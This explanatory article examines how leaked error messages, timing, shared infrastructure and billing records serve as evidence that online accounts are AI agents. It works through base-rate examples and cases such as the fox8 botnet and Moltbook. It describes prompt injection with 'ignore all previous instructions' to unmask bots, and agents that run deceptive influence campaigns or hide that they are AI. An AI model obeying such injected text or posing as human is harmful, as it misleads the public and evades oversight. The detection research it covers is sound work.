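# Errors, timing, infrastructure and billing records as evidence of autonomous AI agents online

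## Operational traces and how to weigh them as evidence

Programs that run on language models now post on social networks, fill in forms, shop and sometimes attack websites, often without declaring what they are. They leave operational traces, which are by-products of running the program rather than the content it exists to produce. Examples include an error message that slips into a post, regular gaps between actions, a server address shared with other accounts, and a charge on a bill. These traces matter because a paragraph from a language model reads the same whether a program posted it or a student copied it across by hand.

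### Agents, harnesses and operators

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it needs other software to carry out what it writes. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines an agent by its tools, which let it do things such as run code or send messages. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts directly in the world towards long-range goals with little human intervention. An image classifier has little agency by this measure, while a program that plans and books a holiday has much more. Together, these definitions describe an AI agent as a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions.

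The software around the model is called the harness, or scaffolding in Chan and colleagues' terms. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Anthropic's guide for developers, describes how the model and harness work together. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far, because the model keeps no memory from one turn to the next. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to open a page or post a text, for example. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back for the next turn. Most operational traces come from the harness, not from the model's prose. The harness passes on errors, waits for timers and runs on a server that someone has to pay for.

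The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent or account. Industry reports sometimes use the word for the AI company instead. For example, *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, lists OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic as operators. The person who gives an agent its task is usually somebody else.

A scripted bot also acts automatically, but it follows a routine that a programmer wrote in advance. If a shop moves its checkout button, a script for the old page may fail, where an agent would read the new page and look for the button. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of how to tell browsing agents apart, makes the same distinction. Pasting a chatbot's comment into a forum is different from both, because a model wrote the words but a person found the thread and posted the comment. A system can also combine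 a plain script with a model, for example by requesting a paragraph every hour and posting it. The model then generates the text but doesn't choose any of the actions.

### Four questions in one

Asking whether an account "is AI" combines four separate questions: whether the account is automated, whether a language model is driving it, whether it is acting without human direction, and who runs it.

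An automated account doesn't necessarily use a language model or act without human direction. An account that posts the weather forecast every morning needs no language model. An agent that drafts replies for a press officer to approve uses one, but a human still directs what goes out.

Human direction is the hardest of these to judge, because autonomy (acting over a stretch of time without a human directing each action) has no natural threshold. In early 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped or a user interrupted it, but the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged that 73% had a human involved in some way, though its classifier tended to overestimate human involvement. The company also couldn't see the whole chain, so an agent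 that looks autonomous to the model provider may have a person reviewing its output later.

Identifying who runs an account can mean naming the model, the company that hosts the agent or the person who started it, and evidence for one of these may not identify the others. Intent is a separate question, because the same behaviour can serve different purposes. HUMAN Security gives the example of an agent that browses products rapidly and completes a purchase, which could be a customer's shopping assistant or a fraud operation.

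### The four traces

| Trace | What produces it | Who can see it | What it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked errors | The harness publishes a refusal or failure message as if it were finished text | Anyone who reads the post | Whether a language model is involved; less firmly, whether the account is automated |
| Timing | A timer (a "heartbeat") wakes the agent at set intervals, or the model takes time to compute between actions | The public, for posts; the website, for clicks and keystrokes | Whether the account is automated; over long periods, whether a human is directing it |
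| Shared infrastructure | An operator, or a company serving many operators, runs agents on the same servers or domains | The website, for addresses; the host, for the customer behind them | Whether a visit is automated; whether several accounts have a common operator |
| Billing and account records | Hosts and model providers meter usage in order to charge for it | The host, the model provider and the payment company | Who runs the agent; for the model provider, also which model it uses |

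Each trace proves less than it seems to. A leaked refusal is good evidence that a model wrote the text, though a person who carelessly pastes a model's output can leak the same sentence. Leaked refusals exposed the fox8 botnet, a network of Twitter accounts. Regular timing points to automation, but the automation may only be a scheduling tool publishing posts that a person wrote.

Shared infrastructure needs careful interpretation now that companies sell agents to the general public. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports measurements of Muse, Meta's personal agent, by the bot-protection company DataDome. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud, and 99.3% of the requests in DataDome's sample came from cloud or content-delivery networks. A visitor with such an address is probably not a person at a home computer, but two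 visitors from the same network may be agents working for different customers. The daily pattern of Muse's traffic was consistent with people using the service rather than with a scheduled crawl.

Billing records come closest to identifying somebody. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that companies that rent out computing power already collect usage data to bill customers and manage resources, and that this data can tie activity to a real-world customer after an incident. Outsiders normally need the company's cooperation or legal authority to see it. The records also have gaps. Anthropic has no reliable way to group separate requests from a customer's software into one agent's session. And an operator who runs a downloadable model on their own hardware bypasses the model provider entirely, as Chan and colleagues point out, so there may be no account with that provider to examine.

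A laboratory study shows how easily a detector can seem to recognize AI when it is detecting something else. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a web browser, and trained classifiers to separate them from human sessions and simulated bots. The classifiers found every agent, but they did so by detecting the automation software between Claude and the browser, which does not generate some of the low-level signals that a physical mouse does. The paper states explicitly that this is not evidence of reasoning. Because the bots were simulated, the result also leaves open whether an ordinary script using the same automation software would look different from an agent.

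### From trace to evidence

A trace supports a hypothesis to the extent that it turns up more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. An investigator's confidence should also depend on how common agents were to begin with.

Take a platform with 100,000 accounts, of which 1% are agents: 1,000 agents and 99,000 people. That 1% is the base rate. A detector finds 95% of the agents, which is its recall, and wrongly flags 2% of the people, which is its false positive rate. It therefore flags 950 agents and 1,980 people. Of the 2,930 flags, 950 are right, so the precision of the detector is about 32%. Two flags in three fall on a human being. (The F1 score, which combines precision and recall in a single figure from 0 to 1, comes to 0.48.)

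Odds give the same result in a form that is easier to extend. Before the detector runs, the odds that a given account is an agent are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the chance that an agent gets one, divided by the chance that a person does:

0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5

Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives 47.5 to 99, and 47.5 out of 146.5 is again 32%.

A second trace that half of all agents and 5% of people show has a likelihood ratio of 10. If it is independent of the first, 475 of the 950 flagged agents and 99 of the 1,980 flagged people will also show it. Among those with both traces, the odds of being an agent rise to 475 to 99, a probability of about 83%. But requiring both traces finds fewer than half of the platform's 1,000 agents.

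Precision therefore depends on the population as well as the detector. On a test set of half agents and half people, the detector in the example would have a precision of 0.98. Choudhary and colleagues report a classifier that used only one of their measurements and found every agent with a precision of 0.33, close to the figure in the worked example. But it did so by calling every session an agent, in a balanced sample where agents made up a third of the sessions. Its likelihood ratio was 1, so its results carried no information about which sessions were agents.

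The false positive rate matters just as much, and 2% may be too low. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study that put detectors' mistaken soft blocks of real traffic at 7% to 15%. With a false positive rate of 7%, precision in the example would drop to about 12%. Estimating any of these rates requires ground truth, or independent knowledge of what each account really was. Researchers who run the agents themselves have this knowledge, but investigators looking at strangers' accounts usually don't.

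The absence of a trace also has a likelihood ratio. In the example, an unflagged account has only about one chance in 1,900 of being an agent, because the detector misses so few agents. The absence of leaked errors, by contrast, is very weak evidence that an account is human. Suppose one agent in a hundred ever leaks an error, and one person in 100,000 ever posts something that looks like one. Seeing such a message then multiplies the odds that the account is an agent by 1,000, while not seeing one multiplies them by 0.99.

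### Independence and forgery

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the traces are independent within each group, meaning that showing one trace does not make the other more likely among people or among agents. Suppose that the 1,980 people in the example were flagged because they use a scheduling service, and that the second trace is a server address the service gives all its customers. Almost all of those people will then show the second trace too, as will the agents if they use the same service. The ratio of 10 shrinks towards 1, and the answer stays near 32% even with both traces.

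Real measurements overlap in this way. When Choudhary and colleagues removed one of their most informative features, their classifiers still found every agent, because the remaining features reflected the same missing mouse signals. This redundancy helps a detector keep working when one input fails, but it can lead an investigator to overcount the evidence, since several features with one cause amount to roughly one piece of evidence. A leaked error and a billing record are better evidence together because they are produced in different ways and held by different parties.

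Traces can also be forged. Web programs conventionally identify themselves with a line of text called the user-agent string, which the sender can set to anything. HUMAN Security compared these strings with the servers behind the requests and found that a significant portion of the visitors claiming to be ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity bots did not come from those companies' infrastructure. The operators of the fake bots wanted the access that websites grant to crawlers they recognise. Forgery raises the chance that something other than the supposed agent would produce the trace, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The reduction is smaller for traces that are harder to fake. Anyone can type a refusal message as a joke, but a payment record in a host's files is much harder to fabricate. Even a genuine payment record can point to the wrong person, though, if the card was stolen or the account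 is in a false name.

### How much web traffic comes from agents

The base rate of agent traffic on the open web is low. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a post on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, announced that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold, with more than half of internet traffic now non-human. That figure covers every kind of bot, including search crawlers and programs that collect training data, and agents in the narrower sense are a small fraction of it. According to Pogorelec, DataDome counted 58.2 million requests from agentic browsers in September 2026, almost five times August's figure. Everything DataDome labels AI agent traffic came to nearly 25 billion requests that quarter, so the September count was under 1% of an average month's total.

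*Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) provides the most direct estimate, based on 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November. AI assistants operating a real browser on somebody's behalf made up 0.2% of visitors, and other bots made up 44%. Excluding those other bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. Packer sells the detection service used to collect the data, and its few dozen customers mostly signed up because they suspected a bot problem, so the sample is not representative. The estimate also includes only agents that the service recognises, and it is based on visits, which may not reflect the share of agents among accounts on a social network.

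A base rate of one in 300, though rough, limits what a single trace can establish. With starting odds of 1 to 299, a flag from the detector in the worked example would be right about 14% of the time. A second, independent trace with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise that to about 61%.

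## Error messages and refusals posted by mistake

A very simple program can post on a social network by filling in a prompt, such as a request for a friendly reply to somebody's post, sending it to a language model and publishing whatever comes back. A refusal comes back as ordinary text, so the program publishes that too unless the operator has added a filter or a person reads the output first.

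Refusals are the best-known leak, because models often mention that they are an AI when they decline a request. Other leaks come from faults in the harness. If it fails to pass on the post the model should answer, the model may generate a request for the missing text, which the harness then publishes. A harness can also publish the prompt in place of the answer. Some models also add a note on how their text meets the instructions, which reveals those instructions to readers.

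### The fox8 botnet

The most detailed study of such leaks, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023), covers the first months of ChatGPT, when the model tended to refuse forbidden requests with a standard message calling itself an AI language model. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" in posts from October 1, 2022 to April 23, 2023, and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

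Most of the accounts were probably not bots. The researchers checked a sample of 100 by hand and judged that 76 belonged to people posting or retweeting things ChatGPT had written, and that the other 24 were likely bots. An account flagged by the phrase alone was therefore a bot about one time in four. That figure depends on the researchers' judgement, since they had no independent knowledge of who ran the accounts.

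While reading the sample, the researchers noticed that some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, including one called fox8. The sites looked like news outlets but copied all their articles from publications such as Forbes, and pop-ups urged visitors to install suspicious software. The three domains shared an IP address and had registration dates of February 8 and 9, 2023.

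Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of these sites, and Yang and Menczer named this group the fox8 botnet. If the hand-checked sample was representative, the search found about 2,200 bots in all, so roughly a thousand belonged to no network that the researchers identified. With a sample of only 100, that last number could be anywhere from a few hundred to nearly two thousand.

The accounts looked ordinary individually but much less natural as a group. Most were more than seven years old, with an average of 74 followers and about 150 tweets, and many posted selfies stolen from other sites. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas real follower counts vary widely. Two of them were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. Their mix of original tweets, replies and retweets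 also varied much less than that of human accounts.

Yang and Menczer collected up to 200 recent tweets from each account and found 1,205 that revealed a language model had written them. In 81% of these, the model was refusing to write something harmful or hateful. Another 12% came from requests beyond its abilities, such as looking up a particular tweet. Some of the tweets mentioned OpenAI, so Yang and Menczer concluded that the botnet used ChatGPT.

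Yang and Menczer suspected that a single set of probabilities determined what each account in the fox8 botnet did and how often, with ChatGPT supplying only the words. If so, fox8 was not a network of AI agents in the strict sense, because the model did not choose the actions. The leaked error messages showed that a model was writing for the accounts, and the rest of the evidence showed that somebody had automated them.

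### Finding the same accounts without the leaks

Yang and Menczer also tested whether existing detectors would have caught the botnet. Botometer, a tool for finding Twitter bots, scores accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and connections. With a threshold of 2.5, it flagged almost none of the fox8 accounts. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT came out, and the accounts behaved like the people in its training data.

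Detectors of AI-written text did little better. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave scores near zero even to the tweets that contained refusals. OpenAI's classifier gave those tweets high scores, but its scores for the botnet's other tweets covered the whole range. Averaging the scores for each account helped, and the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84 on a test set of 1,140 fox8 accounts and 1,140 human accounts.

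The researchers then applied that threshold to 1,986 accounts from a random sample of Twitter activity in May 2023, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand. Only a few looked suspicious, and the researchers could not confirm that any of them used a language model. Very short tweets caused many of the errors. "Thank you" and "amen", for example, both scored above 60, when the threshold was 52.7. The test set had also been half bots, probably a much higher share than on Twitter as a whole.

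### Counting only the careless

A leak search finds an account only if its operator made a mistake and left the result in public view. The number of accounts it finds depends on both how many bots there are and how likely each one is to leak, so the count alone cannot establish either. If a search finds 1,000 leaking accounts, there are 2,000 bots if half of all bots leak, but 200,000 if only one in 200 does.

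About one tweet in a hundred from the fox8 accounts revealed the model, but this rate does not solve the problem because the study included only accounts that had already leaked at least once. Bots with better filters would leak less often, and the study would miss any that never leaked. Rates also differ between operators. DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024) describes a network whose accounts sometimes introduced themselves as OpenAI assistants, but the researcher who documented it found that refusals were rare.

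The same bias affects what investigators learn about the bots' purpose. An instruction to insult somebody is more likely to trigger a refusal than one to praise a cryptocurrency, so the large share of harmful requests among the fox8 leaks does not mean most of the botnet's posts were harmful. Yang and Menczer also make this point, and they say fox8 is probably a small visible part of a larger problem. They warn that repeating the search might become impossible because Twitter had ended free data access for researchers.

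### Shop listings and political networks

The same kind of mistake appeared on Amazon in January 2024. In *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, Tangermann described a dresser whose name was an apology for being unable to fulfil a request because of OpenAI's policy. Another listing still had the placeholders "[task 1]" and "[task 2]" in its description. An Ars Technica article reposted by Low (2024) reported similar errors on products from lawn chairs to religious tracts.

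ChannelX's *Sorry I cannot fulfill this request* (2024) reports that the phrase also appeared on eBay, and attributes it to sellers who generated thousands of listings and published them unchecked. The unfilled placeholders fit that explanation. But the journalists checked the pages but not the sellers' software, and a seller who pasted in text without reading it could have produced the same listing. Amazon removed the titles and promised better review systems, according to the OECD's *AI Refusal Messages Flood Amazon with Bizarre Product Listings* (2024).

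Leaks from political accounts have sometimes also revealed the model and its instructions. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) examined a network of at least 686 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that had posted more than 130,000 replies, many about US elections. In May 2024 one account introduced itself to a senator as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, which often signed its posts. Stray notes repeated the instructions, including one not to mention Israel. Other fragments made sense only as pieces of a prompt that Dolphin's creator had published on his blog.

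Linvill and Warren, of Clemson University, drew these conclusions by reading the posts. Yang, one of the two fox8 researchers, reviewed their findings for NBC News' *An AI-Powered Bot Army on X Spread Pro-Trump and Pro-GOP Propaganda* and supported them. OpenAI declined to comment.

The leaks showed which models the network used but not who ran it. Linvill and Warren inferred the type of operator from the network's size, the care put into its profiles and its choice of targets, which together suggested a domestic campaign rather than a lone enthusiast or a foreign state. The targets also followed the electoral calendar, with posts about the Ohio Senate primary in March and an Arizona congressional primary in July, so a person was presumably choosing the races even if the replies were automated.

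The Australian security company CyberCX had less success in naming an operator, even though one message seemed to point to one. CyberCX used malformed posts to work out how somebody was running at least 5,000 accounts on X. In *Green Cicada Network* (2024), it judged that a system based on a language model almost certainly controlled the accounts as a group. The Australian news outlet Crikey later reported that some of the accounts had posted a message in which the model described itself as bound by the Chinese government's guidelines.

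Such a message suggests a Chinese model, but it is weak evidence of who was using it. CyberCX found links to a researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, and thought that one person with high-end consumer hardware could be behind the whole system. It could not prove that the Chinese government ran the system. CyberCX also saw the network correct its errors over time, so a later search for the same mistakes would probably have found fewer accounts.

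### People behind the refusals

OpenAI can check some of these cases because it has access to the accounts used to send the prompts. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five operations that used its models to write political posts and articles. Some operators published the models' refusals on social media and their own websites, which OpenAI attributed to human error.

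One of these operations was Bad Grammar, a Russian campaign on Telegram. Its posts included refusals, according to The Record. The people behind it used OpenAI's models to generate short political comments and to debug code for a Telegram bot. Some of the posting may therefore have been automatic, but people still chose what to ask the models for.

Autonomy is also hard to infer from the text of more recent operations. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes people who prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write posts in the voices of various Americans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam network in Cambodia that combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot. A victim who received a refusal from that network would not know whether a program had sent it or a scammer had pasted it without reading it.

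Repeated leaks are more informative. When hundreds of accounts post refusals for months and nobody deletes them, probably nobody is reviewing the output. A person could still be directing the campaign closely, because an operator can choose the targets each morning without reading the replies.

A refusal that stands alone as a product name is much harder to explain as a quotation or a joke than a refusal in a tweet. Some error messages are also fake. OpenAI traced one supposed leak, a message about expired credits, to a person who had apparently written it by hand.

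### Asking an account to ignore its instructions

Some users try to make a suspected bot reveal itself by replying with "ignore all previous instructions" and an unrelated request. This is a simple form of prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads acts as an instruction. The trick is older than ChatGPT's refusals. *IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS* describes how users got a Twitter bot, built to promote remote work, to meow and write haiku about pigeons. That bot ran on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

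The best-known case involved an account called Annette, which presented itself as a disappointed Democratic voter. NBC News' *Hunting for AI bots?* (July 2024) reported that Toby Muresianu asked it for a poem about tangerines and it wrote one. X later suspended the account for breaking its rules, but the notice did not confirm that it was a bot. The University of Technology Sydney's *Bot shenanigans* (2024) shows similar replies from suspected Green Cicada accounts.

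A successful test of this kind is better evidence of automation than a refusal found by chance. The investigator chooses the request, so the answer cannot be an old quotation, and the reply suggests that nobody was checking what the account posted. But a person can write a poem about tangerines for fun, especially once the phrase has become a meme. An unusual request and a very fast answer make this explanation less likely.

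A failed test reveals very little, because most people would ignore such a request, and so would an agent with better defences. Know Your Meme's *Why Are Twitter / X Users Trying To Bait Bots* concluded that one version of the phrase no longer seemed to work. The 686 accounts in the Clemson study never answered replies, so nobody could have tested them this way.

In 2026 the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado tried a similar approach on several accounts that were promoting OnlyFans pages on X. The accounts asked him much the same questions and stayed in character when he made obvious attempts to expose them. But when he sent a disguised instruction to reply with the word "Pineapple", one did. Arntz (2026) reviewed the screenshots for the security company Malwarebytes in *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* and called the evidence inconclusive. The reply fits a language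 model working alongside a fixed script, but a curious person could also have worked out the message and typed the word.

### Leaks in 2025 and 2026

Bots still post error messages and refusals by mistake, though investigators now tend to find them alongside other clues. In 2025 the security company Alethea identified at least 400 accounts in a pro-Trump network on X. Alethea's *How the Epstein Files Blew Up a Pro-Trump AI Bot Network* attributes the network's troubles to contradictions rather than refusals, because its posts began to conflict when Trump's supporters disagreed about the Epstein files. Futurism pointed out that sloppy mistakes had exposed these bots and that better-built networks were probably escaping notice.

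In February 2026 the Clemson researchers reported what they believed was a return of Green Cicada. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) examined 130 accounts by Crikey's count, of which 27 claimed to be from Australia, 62 from the United States and 41 from the Philippines. One had asked its readers for a news event so that it could write a relevant post. The researchers also had stronger evidence, including wording and hashtags similar to those of the original network, and location data from X that directly linked eight accounts to China. X suspended accounts in the network after the findings came out, according to ASPI's *X's pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026).

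A smaller case followed in October, when Artur Pokładek received a single comment on a blog post. Writing as friga, he reported in *The Only Comment on My Post About Reviewing AI Was a Bot* that the comment was a set of instructions for writing a casual comment, including rules to remove common signs of AI writing. The instructions told the model to react to a video, but his post had none. He did not know how common such comments were, and said he caught this one only because it malfunctioned.

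These cases cannot show whether leaks have become less common, because none of them gives a rate. But both leaks from 2026 were caused by faults in the harness. In one, the model had not received its news event, and in the other, the prompt itself was posted as the comment. A model that refuses less would not have prevented either mistake.

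## Payment and account records

An unpaid bill can also make an agent fail in public. Most agents reach a language model through an API, an interface for programs, and the provider usually charges by the amount of text sent and returned. Each request carries a secret key that identifies the customer to charge. An agent makes a new request at each step, so a day's work can leave thousands of entries in the provider's records. Its operator may also pay for a server, a domain name and subscriptions to the sites where the agent works.

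When an account runs out of credit, the provider returns an error instead of a reply, and a carelessly written harness could post that error. In June 2024, many people on X believed they had seen this happen.

### The "expired credits" hoax

On June 18, 2024, an account called hisvault.eth posted what looked like computer code during an argument with another user. The text included an error about expired ChatGPT credits, the country label "RU" and an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration in English. The Daily Dot's *‘FSB forgot to pay its bill’* took its headline from a joke about Russia's security service, and the account replied to that joke. Other users copied the text and inserted their own prompts, including one about pineapple on pizza.

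Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) includes a note pointing out that real errors from OpenAI's API have a different format. X users were already rating the note that afternoon.

In October, OpenAI reported in *Hoax* (2024) that the message imitated JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, but was not valid JSON and got the model's name wrong. OpenAI concluded that the message could not have come from its models and that somebody had apparently written it by hand.

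However, OpenAI's models did write the account's earlier replies, on subjects ranging from fantasy gaming to whether the earth is flat. The user had mostly told the model to be argumentative, whatever the subject. OpenAI judged that the activity probably originated in the United States. People who thought a Russian operator was using a language model to write for the account were therefore right about the model but probably wrong about the operator.

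One screenshot shows the original post with five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about it spread at least a thousand times further, so most people saw the message second-hand.

Outsiders could test only the format of the message, and that test is unreliable. A more careful forger could have copied the correct format from OpenAI's public documentation. A genuine harness might also rewrite an error before posting it, so the wrong format doesn't prove that a message is fake. OpenAI could compare the posts with what its models had generated. It found that an insult in one post had not come from the model, and that some other process had apparently added it. Readers can't check this because the company did not publish its logs.

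### What a model provider can see

The same kind of comparison can connect accounts that look unrelated. In February 2026 OpenAI described an operation linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X. One ChatGPT user had generated seven tweets with one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The accounts' follower counts ranged from 827 to more than 600,000. Six matches from one batch are very hard to explain unless the text came from that ChatGPT user, whereas a single match could be a copied post.

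The match does not show how the tweets reached X, and OpenAI could not confirm this. Its records would look the same whether a program posted the tweets or six people were each given one to paste. The accounts also seem to have posted material that OpenAI's models did not generate.

Whether a customer uses the chat window or the API is a better clue to automation. The Cambodian romance scam that combined manual prompting with a chatbot involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, which is consistent with people prompting through ChatGPT and the chatbot running on the API. In another case, OpenAI found that somebody had used its API to generate comments attacking the Anti-Corruption Foundation, founded by the late Russian activist Alexei Navalny. X accounts with no followers then posted the comments as replies. API use makes automation more likely but does not rule out human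 review.

OpenAI often relies on what users type to work out who is behind an account. Some workers in the Cambodian scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who uploaded a report on their own objectives. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. The paper also describes a second group that used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution its members belonged to.

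Other investigations also ended without naming the operators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes suspected fraudulent job applicants whose methods resembled North Korean schemes, but the company could not determine their location or nationality. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) traces posts on five platforms to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

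In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. The accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company.

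This case concerns the copying of a model, but the same reasoning applies to agents acting on websites. Unrelated customers rarely pay with the same card, so a shared card is strong evidence of a common payer. But that payer may be an employer or a reseller, with many people using the accounts. Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions but did not publish the records, and the companies it accused are its competitors.

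### Payment trails in court cases

Prosecutors can combine records from several companies, so court filings often trace payments in more detail. The most detailed example involves scripted bots rather than AI agents. *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), a U.S. Department of Justice indictment, alleges that a musician bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had bots play them on services such as Spotify and Apple Music to collect the royalties.

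Smith had to pay for almost every part of the operation. He bought email accounts in bulk, paid people to register the bots, rented cloud computers and took out family plans on the streaming services because they cost less per user. In October 2017 he emailed himself the arithmetic. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts on each, or 1,040 bots, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day:

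1,040 × 636 = 661,440 streams a day

At half a cent per stream, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

Smith gave dozens of invented names to a service that issued debit cards for company employees, so that the bots would look like separate customers. Between about 2020 and 2023 he moved $1.3 million in royalties to a bank account in the name of SMH Entertainment, and from there to the card service. A streaming platform would have seen many cardholders, but the cards all belonged to one corporate customer of the card service, and the money came from a bank account that Smith controlled. Someone with the platform, card and bank records could trace the royalties from the bots' streams to the payments for the bots' subscriptions.

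The companies that handled Smith's music had suspected him for years. A distributor told him in 2018 that several stores had reported streaming abuse, and in 2019 he demanded that one platform show him proof. He denied everything until at least 2023. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026 and received 18 months in prison in October, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The indictment alleged more than $10 million in fraudulent royalties, but after the sentencing, Compton (2026) reported more than $8 million in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*.

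In this fraud, which the Justice Department said was assisted by "super intelligence", AI made the songs, but the listeners were macros, short pieces of code that played music continuously. Payment records can be excellent evidence of who controlled a set of accounts without showing what kind of software operated them.

A Russian bot farm that US authorities disrupted in July 2024 raises the same problem. The authorities called its Meliorator software AI-enhanced, but the payment and account records mainly helped to identify people. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* reports that the FBI started with a tip from another government agency and obtained the suspect accounts' email addresses from X. The U.S. Department of Justice said the bot farm registered its accounts through private email servers, which depended on two domains from a US provider. CyberScoop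 reported that investigators then traced the email addresses and phone numbers linked to the domain purchases to Meliorator's lead developer.

An outsider could not have learned any of this from those accounts' posts. X held the email addresses, and a different company held the details of the domain purchases.

### Stolen keys and resold access

The customer on a model provider's bill may not be the person running the agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, describes finding credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text, in private messages in the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Anyone who copied an active key could have run a model at the key owner's expense, and OpenAI's billing records would have listed the owner as the customer. Wiz did not report that anyone had done this.

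Resellers separate the payer from the user on a much larger scale. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it found that commercial services were selling it there through networks of fraudulent accounts. One service managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI companies with those from unrelated customers. Two accounts in such a network might share a payment method but serve people with no connection to each other. The provider can identify the network from its own records, but it may need the reseller's records to identify the customer.

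### The owners of Moltbook's agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and soon claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Its database, which a configuration mistake had left open to anyone, listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register. It also had no way to check that an "agent" was a program using a language model, so a human could post as one.

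These figures are good evidence that registrations were a poor measure of how many people were taking part, but much weaker evidence of what the agents were doing. Wiz concluded that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots, but the owner of 88 agents might direct all of them or leave them alone for weeks. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used how regularly agents posted as a sign of autonomy, and found no significant association between it and the characteristics of their owners' Twitter accounts.

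The average also doesn't show how many agents were active or how they were distributed among owners. Li's data cover 55,932 agents that posted or commented over fourteen days, less than 4% of the 1.5 million registered. Unless the collection missed a very large number of active agents, most registered agents were inactive during that time. Wiz did not publish how many agents each owner had, so a few people who registered agents in enormous batches could account for much of the average.

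Outsiders could also tamper with Moltbook's own records. The database exposed every agent's login key, which would have let a stranger post under any agent's name. Wiz showed that existing posts could be changed too by editing one. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw on February 1, a post under an agent's name was weak evidence that the agent, or even its owner, had written it.

### Wallets on a public ledger

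Bank payments are private, but the bank normally knows who its customer is. With many cryptocurrencies, anyone can look up a wallet's balance and every transfer in or out of it on a public ledger, but the ledger identifies the wallet by a string of characters instead of a name.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Schneier published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent called Tenner. The sender said it had a rented server, a limited budget for model calls and a wallet containing $4.75, which it had 24 hours to turn into $10. It also said its rules forbade borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents or claiming to be human when someone sincerely asked.

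According to the email, ordinary payment services were no use because the money would have taken about two days to arrive. An online market that pays agents for small tasks accepted a newly created cryptocurrency key without an identity check. The sender then looked up the market's escrow accounts, which hold the reward until somebody finishes a task. The advertised rewards added up to about twice the money in those accounts. The only task that would have paid out in time required a stake of $13.27, more than the wallet held.

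All of this is self-reported. Schneier described the emails he received as "vaguely coherent" and did not say he had verified their claims. A person could have written the message, or told a model to write it. Anyone who knows the market's escrow addresses can compare the balances with the advertised rewards, and anyone who knows the wallet's address can check whether it ever held $4.75. But the ledger can't show whether a program or a person made a transfer, because both would use the same key.

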